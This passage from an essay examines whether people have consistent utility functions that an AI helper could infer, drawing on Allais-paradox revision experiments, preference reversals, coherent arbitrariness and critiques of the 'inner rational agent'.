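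This structure doesn't exclude any of the degenerate explanations by itself. If her basic wants are all zero, so are the rest. If we reverse the sign of every basic want, the formula reverses every other want too, and the connections between them still hold. If she wants each of her actions for its own sake, r(o) alone determines how much she wants each one, and the impacts are zero. De Font-Reaulx relies on prior information about what people are like to rule out such readings. If we know that Ben hates anchovies and see him pick up a tin of them, we should suspect that he mistook it for tuna. The observer therefore needs some wants to start from, and a reason to prefer a few basic wants to many.

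Inferring the basic want behind a decision is also less certain than de Font-Reaulx's example suggests. Miriam may not mind flu, and may have had the vaccine because her employer insisted. His argument that people's other wants follow from their basic wants and beliefs rests on neuroscience studies that explain motivation as the calculation of expected value. An inconsistent person's wants may not follow this pattern. Someone can want to be healthy, believe that exercise would make her healthier, and still not want to exercise.

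De Font-Reaulx asks what to do about wants that depend on false beliefs, such as whether an AI system should help a man smoke if he smokes only because he thinks it is harmless. The umbrella woman could have the same problem. Suppose 5 of the 7 units she gains by staying dry come from a mistaken belief that getting soaked would give her a cold. Without that belief, a would be 2, and she would want the umbrella only when the chance of rain was above 60%, instead of 30%. An observer who has only the ratio 7:3 can't tell that it depends on a mistaken belief. An observer who has her complete decision rule can look up what she would do if she knew the truth about colds, but still has to decide whether a helper should follow that row or the row for her current beliefs.

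## Do people have a consistent utility function to be found?

Most methods of inferring what a person wants assume that she has a consistent utility function and sometimes fails to act on it. If she has no such function, an observer who corrects for her supposed mistakes will still infer one, but it won't describe what she wants. One test is to show people their inconsistent choices and see whether they change them, since people should want to correct a mistake. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tried this since 2010.

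### Dr S and Dr A

Savage corrected his own answers to Allais by imagining a draw from 100 numbered tickets. With the prizes used earlier, the four options look like this:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

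If the ticket is 12 or higher, options 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do options 3 and 4. If it is 11 or lower, both choices are between a certain million and a 10-in-11 chance of five million. Savage found he preferred the certain million, so he switched from option 4 to option 3, though he still felt "an intuitive attraction" to his original answers.

In 1974, Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) describes their experiment. The 17 people who had violated independence read Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional Dr S. The other 12 read a defence of Allais's pattern, attributed to a fictional Dr A. Everyone then chose again. Most people in both groups kept their original answers, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S. But the choices were hypothetical, and the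 sample of 29 was too small for a statistically significant result.

Experimenters later ran a similar test on 147 people with real money. Of the 60 who had violated independence, 32 switched to following it, and of the 87 who had followed it, 33 switched to violating it, so the overall share violating it stayed at about 41%. At first the violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, but afterwards 50 of the 61 fitted Allais's pattern. Unlike Allais's pattern, the reverse pattern, which nobody had defended, looks like a mistake that people were glad to correct.

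### Breaking a rule one has accepted

People may give way to an argument just because it comes from an expert. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead confronted 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, with rules the subjects had accepted themselves.

Each person first considered six rules for choosing between lotteries, including transitivity and independence. They could accept a rule, which would then determine a later choice for them, or make that choice themselves, and either decision could affect what they earned. Between 82% and 90% accepted each rule. To check whether people would accept any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about 11% accepted these.

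The subjects then made 33 choices designed to tempt them to break the rules. Accepting a rule didn't help them follow it. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, each subject saw every conflict between a rule and their choices on one screen. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

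| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| The six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed something else.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes by the person's own standards. The evidence is strong for repeated choices and for cycles, where people mostly corrected themselves. It is weaker for independence, the axiom that Allais rejected. People left nearly half of those conflicts unresolved, perhaps because they didn't understand them or were getting tired. Across all six rules, they left 31% of conflicts unresolved the first time they faced a rule and 40% the last time,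 but that difference too could be due to chance.

Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested only independence and its opposite on 500 people online. When people's choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. When the choices conflicted with the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. Far fewer people had accepted the opposite rule, but they were just as willing to change their choices to fit it. Online subjects pay less attention, so this may be partly noise. It may also mean that some people follow whatever rule they are shown.

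Another online result weakens the case that people revise their choices to fit independence because they are thinking clearly. Among people with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the rule. If everyone would adopt independence on reflection, we would expect the better reasoners to favour it more.

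### Second thoughts about retirement

Because a complicated rule is hard to assess, *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) splits independence into six simpler principles. One requires people to treat a two-stage gamble like a one-stage gamble with the same overall chances. The researchers asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investment choices that involved only probabilities of 25% and 50%.

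When two answers conflicted, the student saw both, considered whether it made sense to answer differently, and could revise them. Of the 275 students invited back two to four weeks later, 237 returned and repeated the procedure. These students revised 46.0% of their inconsistent choices. Inconsistencies between different descriptions of the same choice fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and intransitive choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

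The exception was the principle that a choice shouldn't depend on what might have happened instead. Students didn't come to violate it less often, so at least some of them may really care about what might have been.

Benjamin and colleagues also showed students pairs of answers that were already consistent, and students changed these only 1.9% of the time. This rules out students changing answers at random because someone had asked. They may still have felt pressure to be consistent, because a student who thought the researchers wanted consistency would also change only the inconsistent answers. Benjamin and colleagues consider this pressure the central limitation of every method that explains to people how their choices break an axiom.

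One of their results supports treating inconsistency as noise. They fitted a model in which each student has a fixed degree of risk aversion and makes random errors. After both rounds of revision, the variance of the errors was 70% lower, but average risk aversion had not changed systematically. So if the students' final answers are the right ones, an observer who had fitted the model to their first answers would have got average risk aversion roughly right. But the estimates are imprecise, and the model assumes that every student has a utility function, so it can't test whether they do.

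### Which choice was the mistake?

There is usually more than one way to make inconsistent choices consistent. Let the utility of nothing be 0 and that of $5 million be 1. Someone who switches from option 4 to option 3, as Savage did, must value $1 million at more than 10/11. Someone who keeps option 4 and switches from option 1 to option 2 must value it at less than 10/11. Both people are now consistent, but they have different utility functions. If the wording of the question influences which choice a person changes, it also influences the utility function we infer.

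Dietrich and colleagues think that something like this happened to Savage. He knew the prizes and their probabilities, he hadn't reasoned badly, and he hadn't acted against his better judgment, so he had made none of the errors that economists usually try to correct. He ended up with option 3 because he approved of describing the gambles as tickets. Someone else might follow every step of his argument and still prefer option 4, or return to it on seeing the original description again.

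Savage illustrated his idea of error with a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would add $93.85, which seems trifling next to the price of the car, so he is tempted to order it. But he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. Savage says the man realises he has made an error. As Dietrich and colleagues point out, though, Savage doesn't explain why the second way of looking at the price is correct.

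In the formal problem, the wording of a question is part of the situation s that the person perceives. The decision rule h therefore has separate rows for the original description, the tickets, a person who has just heard Dr S and a person who has just heard Dr A. An observer with the whole table could look up the result of every revision experiment, but would still need a normative assumption about which row to trust.

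We can reasonably assume that considered choices count for more than hasty ones. This lets us infer what the woman whose umbrella hangs behind the door wanted. However we ask, she will say that she would have taken the umbrella if she had noticed it, and nearly everyone would agree that failing to notice it was a mistake. But if someone's considered choice depends on who spoke to her last, we need more than this assumption to infer what she wants.

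### Preferences made up on the spot

Sometimes a person's preference seems to depend on how we measure it. In the three experiments of Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, people chose between a bet with a better chance of winning and a bet with a bigger prize, and later put a price on each one separately. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the other.

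Suppose a woman chooses a 90% chance of £4 over a 20% chance of £18. She then says the lowest price she would accept is £3 for the first bet and £4 for the second. If these prices are what the bets are worth to her, the expected utility of the first is u(£3) and that of the second is u(£4), so she should have chosen the second.

Slovic and Lichtenstein argue that the reversal occurs because people start from the amount they could win when they name a price, which favours the bet with the bigger prize. A defender of stable preferences could accept this and say that the woman has one preference, which at least one of the two methods distorts. Prospect theory similarly reconciled two ways of measuring utility. But we can't tell from her answers alone whether to correct the choice, the prices or both.

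A harder problem comes from experiments in which Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that social security digits affected what people would pay. An arbitrary number influences the first price a person names, and the person's other prices then fit sensibly around it. The experimenters called this pattern coherent arbitrariness.

To see why this is a problem, take some invented prices for two bottles of wine:

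| Number she has just considered | Price for the ordinary bottle | Price for the better bottle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | £8 | £12 |
| 80 | £20 | £30 |

Each row is consistent, so an observer who saw only one would find nothing wrong. An observer who saw both could infer that she prefers the better bottle, because she would pay 50% more for it in either case, but not how much money either bottle is worth to her. He might correct the bias by finding the price she would name without an arbitrary number in mind, but that price may not exist if she has never decided how much wine is worth and any way of asking gives her a starting point.

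### The inner rational agent

In 2016 Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that attempts to find people's true preferences by removing biases from their choices assume an "inner rational agent". This is a hidden chooser with consistent preferences, whose decisions are distorted by human psychology. They argued that psychology gives no evidence that such an agent exists.

Dietrich and colleagues, including Sugden, develop the argument. Economists who correct biases often describe the better choice as the one a person would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, but such a person might not have consistent preferences. Savage's first two answers contradicted each other, and no lapse of attention or self-control explains why.

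Some economists identify the inner agent with slow, deliberate reasoning, which can overrule quick intuitions. But reasoning needs something to start from. Savage's argument about the tickets started from his intuitive preference for a guaranteed million over a 10-in-11 chance of five million, so its conclusion was no more secure than that intuition. Broome, the philosopher who described Maurice, doubts that people can reason their way to satisfying a requirement of rationality just by believing in it. Maurice could accept that his preferences shouldn't be circular without knowing which of the three to give up.

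The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended talk of underlying preferences in a 2016 reply, which Benjamin and colleagues summarise. He says that economists can usefully attribute a stable preference to someone without supposing that it exists inside them. He treats the preference as an account of what matters most to the actual person, "which the agent can affirm or dispute". He concedes that it would be a problem if we could not learn about such preferences from people's behaviour. Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to do so.

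Hausman's reply removes the need for a hidden chooser, but it depends heavily on whether the person affirms the account and would still affirm it if someone described it differently. The evidence suggests that this varies with the kind of inconsistency. Most people seem willing to give up a cycle, or a choice they made differently a few minutes earlier. Many won't give up Allais's pattern, even after hearing the best-known argument against it.

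### Values without a common scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that a utility function can be the wrong description of what someone values even if she made no mistakes. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a utility function records only the result. Suppose a woman turns down a well-paid job because taking it would be disloyal to a friend. A helper who knows only that the job has low utility for her can't tell what she would want if the friend urged her to take it, or whether she would turn down other jobs for the same reason. She may also not have settled how much money loyalty is worth to her until she has to choose between them.

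Reward functions are also limited because they attach a number to each state and action. If someone wants to visit her mother once a week, a fixed reward for each visit doesn't capture this, because she would earn the most reward by visiting every day. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest formal languages that describe patterns over time, and reward machines, which keep track of what has already happened. The observer could also add the number of days since the last visit to the state, but would have to know that this number matters to her.

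For values that a person hasn't traded off against each other, they suggest partial orders, which leave some pairs of options unranked, or utilities that are ranges or lists of numbers. They also want models of how people make such trade-offs, and models that treat human error as the result of limited time and mental effort.

They would still use reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. A general-purpose AI assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant, which everyone affected should help to negotiate. Such an assistant might tell the umbrella woman that rain is likely and leave the decision to her, without estimating a:b. This avoids most of the inference problem, but the assistant still has to know that she would find the reminder useful and that she cares about things like staying dry.

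Armstrong defended utility functions on the grounds that people without one can lose value for no gain. For example, suppose a woman can't rank a job in Rome against a job in Oslo, and adding a £1,000 bonus to either job wouldn't make her prefer it. She might swap Rome with the bonus for Oslo, and then swap Oslo for Rome without the bonus. Neither swap would seem wrong to her, but she would end up £1,000 worse off.

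*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* denies that rationality requires a complete ranking, and holds that an agent can avoid such exploitation without one. The woman could refuse any option that is worse than one she has already given up. If she had given up Rome with the bonus, she would keep Oslo when offered Rome without it. But her choice would then depend on what she was offered before, so an observer who looks for a single utility function over cities and money may mistake this sensible policy for inconsistency.

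### When the conflict remains

A helper sometimes has to act before anyone has resolved the conflict. One possibility is to accept an incomplete ranking. Bernheim and Rangel's version gives no advice to the umbrella woman, but a range of utilities does better. If she takes the better action more often than the worse one, a:b is between 1:1 and 9:1. Setting b to 1, the gain from taking the umbrella when rain has probability p is between

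2p − 1 and 10p − 1.

Above a 50% chance of rain, both numbers are positive and the helper should hand her the umbrella. Below 10%, both are negative and it should leave the umbrella at home. Between 10% and 50%, the ranking doesn't determine what the helper should do.

The helper could also attribute several utility functions to one person. The man who wants one drink early in the evening and a second after finishing the first might have a different function at each time. If the helper acts only when both functions agree, it is again using an incomplete ranking. If it also acts when they disagree, it has to decide how much weight to give each function, and his behaviour doesn't determine those weights.

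The remaining option is to ask the person to decide, which is close to what both Hausman and Benjamin et al. have in mind. Her answer is better evidence of a settled preference if it stays the same when we change the wording, the order of the questions and the time of day. An observer who knew her whole decision rule could look up her answer under each of these changes. If the answers differ, she may have no settled preference, and asking her may lead her to form a new one. On a morning with a 30% chance of rain, the helper could hold out the umbrella and ask whether she wants it, but her answer might depend on whether the helper mentioned the rain or the umbrella's weight.
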